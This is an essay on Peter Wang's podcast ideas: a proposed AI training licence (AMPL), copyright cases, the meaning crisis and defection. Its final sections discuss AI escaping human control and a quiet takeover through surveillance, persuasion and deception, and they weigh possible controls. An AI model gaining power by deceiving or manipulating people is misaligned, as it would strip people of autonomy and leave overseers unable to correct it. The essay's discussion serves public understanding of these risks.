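European courts have divided in the same way. On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the finished model did not store them. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because they output them almost intact in response to simple prompts, and that this was unlawful reproduction. Both rulings may be correct, since they concerned different models. Both were first-instance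 decisions, and Getty won permission to appeal.

In the United States, even proof that a model stores its training text like a zip file might not decide a copyright case. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude held compressed copies of the authors' books, and still ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude passed their text on to users.

### How AMPL would work

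Wang had been working for about a year and a half on the Anaconda ML Public License, or AMPL, a family of licences in the style of Creative Commons, whose standard terms let authors share their work in advance. As he described it, AMPL has four parts:

1. The author declares that a human made the work and asserts an "AI right" over it. Any copyright continues separately.
2. The author chooses conditions. One might allow free training if educators and researchers can use the resulting model free of charge. Another might require payment once a commercial product passes some threshold.
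3. The declaration accompanies the work, as a link on an essay, for instance, or a setting in a social media profile.
4. A developer who trains on the work takes on the conditions, and has to give the model's users certain freedoms in turn.

Wang called the last part viral. He had in mind the GPL, a software licence that requires anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code to offer it on the same terms.

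In Rutt's example, he writes a new essay for the website Medium and links it to "AMPL 3.2", a version number he made up, before any bot has downloaded it. Under those terms, nobody may train a model on the essay unless the model is free for education and research. A company that charges universities would then have to leave the essay out of its training data or change its prices. No company would change its prices for one essay, so the condition would influence companies only if a great many authors chose it.

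The problem with payment is the amount. If a 2,000-token essay by Rutt goes into a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and the developer divides a billion dollars in proportion to length, he gets about 13 cents. A fairer formula would have to measure how much each work contributed to the model, and Wang did not offer one. He wanted authors and artists to keep "some kind of livelihood", but individual fees would do little for most of them. Licence conditions also accumulate, because a model trained on a million licensed works has to satisfy the strictest terms among them, and some authors' terms may contradict others'.

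Wang based the AI right on "the moral rights of man" instead of copyright. The phrase confuses natural rights, which people are supposed to have whatever the law says, with the moral rights of authors, which are part of copyright law in France and many other countries. The latter protect the author's name and the integrity of the work, even after a sale. Rutt's example was a songwriter who can forbid a Nazi party to use a song. American law grants authors these rights only for certain works of visual art. They would support a demand for credit, but hardly a fee or a duty to give researchers a free model.

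### Owning your own words

Rutt compared AMPL to a rule on The WELL, an online community he had belonged to for 35 years. Under "You Own Your Own Words", members may not quote even a sentence of one another's posts without permission. Wang thought this norm was different because it lets people speak freely among themselves, whereas AMPL would give authors a say in the economic use of their work. He also disliked the word "own". Like Jefferson, he compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which fits the non-rivalrous goods discussed in EP 16 (2019). Rutt answered that the rule resembled an author's moral right and was not presented as copyright, since the only penalty for breaking it was expulsion.

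Wang's objection is in tension with his own proposal. He rejected a blanket right to deny people the use of words, and he called it insane to let anyone own a thought. Yet AMPL would let an author set conditions on what a model learns from an essay, including ideas that any human reader may use freely. He could reply that a model trained on millions of works to compete with their authors differs from a human reader. That may be so, but his argument would then depend on scale and competition, and he would have to say how much of either would create a right.

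### What would bind a developer who never agreed?

Wang's best precedent is software, which people mostly use under licences instead of relying on copyright's general rules. Those licences bind users either because they click to accept a contract or, as with the GPL, because copyright would forbid the copying without permission. But if training is fair use, a developer needs no permission and can ignore the conditions. Downloading a public page with a crawler doesn't usually involve accepting a contract either, and American courts generally want evidence that a user had notice of online terms and accepted them. In 2024 Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, ruling that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts, because this would amount to a private copyright system.

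The duties passed on with the model are even weaker. To bind someone who receives only the weights, the licensor would need a right in them. The investment firm Variant argues in *License to Distill* that copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because a training process sets them rather than a person. Stasenko wrote in an essay for OpenUK that "there is no GPL for weights."

EU law provides a stronger basis for refusing AI training. A 2019 directive lets copyright holders opt their online works out of commercial text and data mining in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and its preamble extends this to training done elsewhere. A refusal written into AMPL might therefore have legal effect in the EU, though as an exercise of copyright rather than a new AI right.

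This partly answers a problem Wang himself raised, that a company could train a model in a permissive country, carry it home on a flash drive and lie about where its weights came from. Controlling the sale of models is easier than finding out where they were trained, but a regulator would still need to know what data they were trained on.

Rutt worried that restrictions on new work could protect incumbents from newcomers, because developers have already collected most of the public web. Wang said that anyone who trains on undeclared material is gambling on how the courts will rule, and that businesses would prefer models they "know they're not going to get sued for". The legal risk gives companies a reason to want licensed data, but it doesn't remove the incumbents' head start.

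Rutt concluded that only a statute would work, because judges can't stretch two-dimensional law into extra dimensions. He expected the intellectual property lobby, which he considered the strongest in Washington, to write it. Wang's licence may be more useful as a draft for such a law than as a contract.

### Voices and likenesses

Deepfakes also involve rights over a person's likeness, which are separate from copyright and differ between American states. Wang described a voice actor who sells a recording for an insurance advertisement. If the buyer can train a model on it and produce a 90 per cent imitation, every job the actor takes reduces the chance of another. Rutt vaguely recalled a similar dispute and attributed it to Microsoft, but it involved OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT voice in 2024 after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers.

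A New York case soon tested Wang's example. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 the judge dismissed most of their federal claims, since copyright in a recording does not cover a new imitation of the voice, but allowed claims under New York's likeness and consumer protection laws to proceed. State law therefore gave the actors the kind of claim Wang wanted a new right to provide, and the court did not have to decide who owns an essence.

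### AMPL after January 2025

Wang planned to hold workshops in early 2025 and produce a first draft of the licence. That April, he and Chandler Vaughn, described as his company co-founder, proposed "a new route forward" at Harvard, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *New Legal Directions for a Global AI Commons* (2025). He later promised an Austin audience an update that would include feedback from sceptics, according to Meetup's *Building the Innovation Commons for AI*. Neither he nor Anaconda appears to have published a draft.

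A group called AI Commons is working on a licence with the same initials as Wang's, but there is no evidence that the two projects are connected. AI Commons' *AMPL* describes version 0.9, which has a permissive base and four optional modules. One module makes models trained on a work carry the same licence, and another asks for payments above a revenue threshold. The licence closely resembles Wang's plan, but AI Commons spells out the initials differently, traces its work to 2018 in *Silence is not a license. Permissions must be explicit*, and does not list Wang in *People*.

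Wang had hoped to begin with Bluesky. In late 2024 a developer posted a dataset of a million public Bluesky posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users were furious, and some sent death threats. According to Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, the developer apologised and removed the dataset within 12 hours, although its description had forbidden uses such as building bots or generating fake content. Others soon posted larger collections. Wang concluded that an open network has to deal with what users want, which is a separate question from what the law allows.

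In March 2025 Bluesky proposed its own system, in which users could allow or refuse each of four uses of their data, or leave the choice "undefined". That would be the default, and it lets each project decide for itself, as the Fediverse Report explains. At a gathering of Bluesky developers, Wang wanted regulators to enforce these choices, according to notes by an attendee, reiver, who thought this would do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. Others there pointed out that a blanket "no AI" setting would also block spam filters and tools that find hate speech. The proposal then stalled at the company, according to a comment on *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026). In April 2026 outside developers adopted a more detailed version that separates training from other uses, such as drawing on someone's post to answer a question.

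Three broader schemes compete with Wang's proposed licence. Creative Commons introduced CC signals in June 2025 because its ordinary licences cannot restrict uses that copyright law allows, as its *Update on CC Signals* explains. The comic artist David Revoy objected that Creative Commons should instead enforce its existing licences against AI crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI systems use content. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched by a group of publishers and technology companies in September 2025, attaches machine-readable terms and prices to web pages.

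| Scheme | What people can state | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AMPL, as Wang described it | Conditions on access and payment, with duties passed on to the model | An asserted right that no statute recognises |
| Bluesky's proposal | Yes, no or nothing on generative AI, links to other networks, bulk datasets and archiving | Goodwill |
| CC signals, as launched | What they want in return, such as credit, support or openness | Goodwill and shared norms |
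| IETF preferences | Which automated uses they allow | Goodwill, and possibly EU law on reservations |
| RSL | A licence and a price, for each crawl or each answer | Contracts, and servers that can turn crawlers away |

AMPL requires the most of developers but has the weakest means of enforcement. White, a writer on technology, supports Bluesky's proposal but notes that it and CC signals depend on the goodwill of scrapers, and that some AI companies have ignored existing signals or used pirated material. RSL comes closest to binding developers who never agreed to it, because a server can withhold a page until the crawler has a licence. That works only while the server has the sole copy, and Bluesky's design, which Wang helped to promote, makes public posts easy for anyone to copy.

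## Why Wang thinks modern society is failing, and what he says of AI risk

Wang wanted AMPL to give authors a say in what happens to their work. He thinks people lack a similar say in much of the rest of their lives, and that this helps explain the "meaning crisis", a feeling in rich countries that life has no point. His theory, which he gave in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Peter Wang* (2021), is that people get meaning from making decisions that have consequences. He and Rutt spent Currents 092 (2023) working out what the theory implied.

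### Consequential choices

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Peter Wang on The Meaning Crisis and Consequentiality*, Wang sets several conditions for a choice to give meaning:

1. The person really chooses, or comes as close to it as free will allows.
2. The choice is irreversible. If the person can undo it with Ctrl-Z, it doesn't count.
3. The person can perceive the effects.
4. The person can trace those effects back to the choice.
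5. The outcome is uncertain enough to take the person a little outside their comfort zone.

Rutt assumed that the effects had to arrive within a day or two, but Wang disagreed. He said a baby knows only that some things hurt and that sugar tastes sweet, but people who understand more of the world can follow longer chains of cause and effect. Trust extends these chains further, because people can rely on what their friends understand.

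Rutt gave an example from his farm, where a fallen tree had blocked a steep trail. He had to decide whether to cut it himself or fetch the tractor, where to start, and whether to cut from above or below so that the wood wouldn't trap the saw. A mistake could have broken his leg. He compared this with being a middle manager and going to meetings about when to schedule the next meeting.

Wang uses the term "as-if choice" for a choice that feels real but changes little. Rutt's example was the 200 kinds of shampoo at Walgreens, a US drugstore chain. He had used the same one for about 50 years and couldn't tell it from his wife's. Wang said companies invent such differences because people want to feel like free agents. He also counted a higher credit limit and a move to a bigger house as as-if choices, because they leave people with fewer options later. But a mortgage is highly consequential by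 his own conditions, and the buyer may simply not see where it leads.

Medieval cathedral masons are a harder case because they spent their lives on buildings that even their children would not see finished, so they could not perceive the final effect of their work. Wang answered that belief can take the place of observation. A mason who was sure that God valued the work had a complete chain of cause and effect in his head, and Wang thinks that is enough to make his choice meaningful. But by that standard, a shopper who believes that an expensive shampoo will impress her friends has also made a meaningful choice.

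Rutt asked why such choices should amount to a crisis. Fridman had raised a similar objection in 2021, and Wang had conceded that gaining status does provide meaning. He complained that status games waste resources and leave the players dependent on whoever controls the fuel and factories. Those are good reasons not to play, but they don't show that the players find the games meaningless.

Social media influencers present the opposite problem. Their decisions about how to appear can win or lose deals worth 100,000 dollars, so the consequences are large and easy to see. Wang accepted that their choices were meaningful, though unpleasant, because meaning is different from happiness. He thought they still felt something was missing because they lived almost entirely in a virtual social world. He also described an investment banker who wins the career contest, buys a 10-million-dollar flat in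 Manhattan and wonders what it was all for. The banker is nearly a counterexample, having real stakes and visible results but no sense of meaning.

Choices alone did not answer Rutt's question, so Wang blamed the loss of connection with other people, with ancestors and descendants, and with anything sacred. He had already said that consequential choices were only one source of meaning and that being present was another, an idea he credited to a friend called Chandra. He also thought that people who try to change their lives need a community, because without one they end up lonely or return to their old ways. Connection makes the cathedral example easier to explain, because the mason belonged to a shared project. Wang's original formula is too strong as a full theory of meaning, but consequential choices may be one ingredient.

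### Vervaeke and the psychologists

When Wang turned to the loss of the sacred, Rutt called it "pure Vervaeke", after John Vervaeke, a University of Toronto cognitive scientist who popularized the term "meaning crisis" with a 2019 lecture series. In Rutt's summary, people in the West used to believe in two worlds, earth and heaven, and many educated people stopped believing in heaven after the Enlightenment. Vervaeke argues that they also lost practices and communities that had cultivated wisdom, and he wants to build new ones. The crisis he describes therefore began centuries ago, whereas Wang attributes as-if choices mainly to modern mass production and advertising.

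Psychologists divide meaning differently. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* (2025) describes a tentative consensus that a sense of meaning combines purpose, coherence and mattering. Coherence, the feeling that one's life makes sense, resembles Wang's requirement that people can trace effects to causes. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) defines mattering as the feeling that one's life has significance and is "consequential", which is even closer to Wang's theory.

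Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning is about mattering*, surveyed 168 students and 442 online participants twice, a month apart. In both groups, a sense of mattering predicted how meaningful people later judged their lives to be. In an earlier survey of 314 social media users, they found that mattering was distinct from a sense of control. These findings support Wang's emphasis on consequences more than his emphasis on choice. A parent can matter greatly to a baby without making any dramatic decision. The studies did not test whether irreversible or risky choices make life feel more meaningful.

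Wang also claimed that as-if choices are mainly a middle-class problem, because the poor and the very rich face decisions with real stakes. Comparisons between countries offer some support for this. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that in a study of 22 countries, middle-income nations scored higher on meaning and purpose than rich ones. But religion may explain the pattern. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a similar pattern across 132 countries in 2014 and attributed it largely to stronger religious belief in poorer nations, which fits Vervaeke's explanation better than Wang's. National averages also can't show whether poorer people within a country find their lives more meaningful.

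### How decency became a "sucker's bet"

By 2026, Wang had a broader diagnosis. In *Peter Wang on the Metaphysics of Quality, Sucker's Bets, and Ofness* (EP 343), he starts from the ideas of Robert Pirsig, who wrote *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*. Pirsig divided the world into four levels (physical, biological, social and intellectual), each built on the one below. Wang is interested in how a larger whole restrains its parts. For example, the immune system attacks a cancer cell that takes resources for itself, and a tribe resists a person who takes too much.

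He calls this kind of taking defection, which means gaining privately at the expense of a group whose cooperation one benefits from. A hunter might hang back where the animals can't kick him, or steal an extra piece of meat for his child. Rutt said that defection usually helps the individual, at least in the short term, and that almost every social system tries to restrain it.

Wang took one explanation of how humans managed this from the book *Death from a Distance*. In most social species, a challenger risks serious injury by attacking the dominant male. But humans can throw rocks, so several weaker people can attack a stronger one together with little risk to each. The strongest member of the group then has to care what the others think.

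Wang believes modern systems have weakened this restraint by letting people, identities and money move. Defectors can keep their gains, leave before anyone responds and gather with others like themselves. People who follow the rules share whatever is left, so decency becomes a "sucker's bet", a phrase he credited to Rutt and Jordan Hall. Wang suggested this might be the root of everything wrong with Game A.

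Wang contrasted the present with Adam Smith's time, when merchants had to face their neighbours the next day. He said nobody then could take ill-gotten gains to a foreign country and buy a private army. Mobile wealth is older than Wang suggests, although far more people can move money now. In Smith's time the East India Company, which Smith criticised at length, had its own army in India, and its officials brought fortunes home to buy estates and seats in Parliament.

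### Mobility helps both sides

A simple game shows when Wang's argument works. Two people meet, and each can pay 1 to give the other 3. If both pay, each gains 2. If only one pays, the cheat gains 3 and the victim loses 1, after which the victim refuses to pay again. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

| Player | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Cooperator with a reliable partner | 20 |
| Cheat who cannot leave | 3 |
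| Cheat who finds a new victim every round | 30 |
| Cheat who spends a round searching between victims | 15 |

Cheating beats cooperation only if cheats can find new victims quickly. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar made a similar argument about animals in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Organisms* (1993). They found that free-riders who move easily can undermine cooperation, but suspicion of strangers and gossip about cheats can limit the damage.

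Victims can also switch partners. A victim who loses 1 to a cheat and then finds a reliable partner finishes the ten rounds with 17, while one who can't leave finishes with −1. In *Know When to Walk Away* (2004), Athena Aktipis simulated agents that left any partner who defected, and found that this rule could sustain cooperation. Cooperators who find one another stay together, so cheats increasingly meet other cheats.

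In Currents 092 (2023), Wang said the internet lets scattered people "find their tribe", as open-source programmers have done. In EP 343 (2026), he said people will "vote with their feet" when a society stops punishing defectors.

Mobility therefore does the most harm when it is unequal. A factory owner can move money abroad in a day, but a worker with a house and children at the local school can't easily follow it. Cheats also benefit when they can take their gains to places where people don't know what they did. This version of the argument is narrower than Wang's but easier to act on, because a government could trace money and share records of fraud without making it harder for people to move.

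### Joint attention, micro-abdications and a currency for harm

Before people throw rocks at a strong defector, each needs to know that the others will throw too. Wang's idea of joint attention helps explain how they could know. In joint attention, many people watch the same thing and everyone knows that everyone else knows about it. An Amber Alert, the American emergency message about an abducted child, works this way. But a million people can learn of a wrong from their personalised feeds without any of them knowing who else has heard.

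Wang considers joint attention a scarce resource that social media has badly damaged. In 2019 he put much of the blame for poor sensemaking on how individuals filter information. The loss of joint attention is a further problem that nobody can solve alone, since one careful reader can't make a whole town aware of the same facts.

But he also holds individuals responsible. Members of Rutt's circle use "Moloch" for competition that pushes everyone towards results nobody wants. Wang says Moloch is the sum of "micro-abdications", moments when people swipe to the next image instead of facing something uncertain and making a choice. Rutt says Instagram employs psychologists, a thousand or more by his guess, to keep people swiping.

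Rutt and Wang also disagreed slightly about business. Rutt blamed the search for the highest return on money. Wang replied that water purifiers can make money too, and that people who build gambling apps lack an inner sense that they shouldn't. He had once dropped a profitable idea for a wellness product because he couldn't have explained to his children how he made the money. His restraint is admirable, but if decent people really are at a disadvantage, someone less scrupulous can sell the product instead, so personal courage can't do much unless the incentives also change.

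Wang offered one thought experiment about changing them, a currency that records harm alongside money. He suggested using complex numbers, which have a "real" part and an "imaginary" part marked by *i*. A company that earned 100 dollars while doing 5 million units of damage to human thriving would record:

100 − 5,000,000*i*

Adding more dollars would not cancel the damage, because the real and imaginary parts stay separate. But complex numbers have no natural order from smaller to larger, so an investor choosing between 100 − 5*i* and 50 − 2*i* would still have to decide how much harm a dollar is worth. Someone would also have to measure the harm and make the company pay for it. A carbon tax does this for one kind of harm, which can be measured fairly well in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but loneliness and lost sleep have no comparable unit.

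Wang's more fundamental remedy is for people to see themselves differently. He uses "ofness" to mean being both distinct from a larger whole and part of it, and his secular idea of the sacred is to keep both in mind. He looks around his room and thinks about how many people it took to discover and make everything in it. Rutt's more practical version is that a sacred attitude helps people deal with systems too complex to analyse piece by piece. People who feel part of a group have less reason to cheat it. But the feeling doesn't protect them from people who lack it, and cheats who move around look for trusting newcomers.

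### AI that outruns people

Wang said in EP 278 of The Jim Rutt Show (2025) that the world's cybernetic systems were already running ahead of people and could escape their control. He said the only honest and moral response for now was to make as many people as possible aware of this and raise the level of debate. He wanted people to discuss the technology itself instead of fighting a culture war over it.

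His own example of fighter jets suggests that awareness is not enough. Some jets detect that a pilot has blacked out and fly themselves until the pilot recovers, which has saved lives. Pilots can trust the system because engineers decided what it should do and tested it, and that trust depends little on public understanding. People can therefore control a system that acts faster than they can. A fast system is much more dangerous when nobody can check its goal, and knowing about the danger doesn't provide a way to stop it. Public understanding could still help indirectly if it led voters to demand tests and limits.

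Wang had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 that financial markets were already a superintelligence outside any individual's control, and that the people closest to them exploit their position. He expected AI to develop in a similar way. The comparison suggests a remedy he didn't mention, because people can sometimes interrupt a system that no individual controls. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast.

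### Organs, cancer and rivalry

AI came up only at the end of EP 343 (2026). Wang thought it could change people collectively much more than individually. He said its possibilities look extremely dangerous to people who think mainly about whether their own side or China will have it. He had also complained that discussions of technology are reduced to "doomer" against "foomer", words he didn't define but used for opponents and supporters of the technology. They aren't true opposites, because "foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, and many people who expect that are afraid of it.

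Wang illustrated what is wrong with rivalry by imagining a liver and a pancreas fighting to take over a body that needs both. But a country or company can prosper after its rival fails, while a liver gains nothing by defeating a pancreas, because organs grow from the same fertilised egg and die together. Rivalry can also make AI more dangerous. A developer that skips safety tests may get ahead while everyone shares the risk, which is defection in Wang's sense.

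Bodies don't rely on harmony alone, either. Earlier in the same episode, Wang described immune cells attacking a cancer. Aktipis's later book, *The Cheating Cell* (2020), treats cancer as a breakdown of cooperation among cells. If the comparison holds, society needs something like an immune system for AI, which Wang did not describe. It would need inspectors who can find dangerous projects, the power to stop them, and a way to tell whether a particular AI system is behaving like an organ or a tumour.

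In 2021 Wang imagined robots in a swarm living like cells in a body, which get sugar and oxygen when they need them and can't explain why. He thought this would feel like serendipity, and predicted that systems that give their members a feeling of agency would win out over those that feel controlling. By his 2023 standard, however, people in that position would lose a main source of meaning, because they couldn't trace what happened to them back to their own choices. Even an AI that arranged everything for their good could leave them with only as-if choices.

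Wang's more recent warnings are similar. Plutopia News Network's *Peter Wang* (2026) summarises his view that AI is less likely to cause a violent takeover than a quiet loss of autonomy through surveillance, persuasion and manipulation. He said he didn't worry much about "the Skynet stuff", meaning the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He argued that anyone who wanted to take over humanity with AI would avoid looking like a film villain and would use cute toys like Furbies to listen to families and nudge their decisions. This changes what a takeover would look like but doesn't make one less likely. Many doomers also fear an AI that gains power by deception.

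In the same interview, he called for a "constitutional approach to intelligence" that would limit concentrations of technological power and support local and open AI. He also cited a Vatican summit on AI and nuclear weapons in warning against using poorly understood AI in military decisions. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes what was probably the same event, a July 2026 conference where Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. Such a treaty would be a more definite control than anything Wang proposed to Rutt. He also gave Rutt no probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether he thinks one is unlikely or only less urgent than manipulation.
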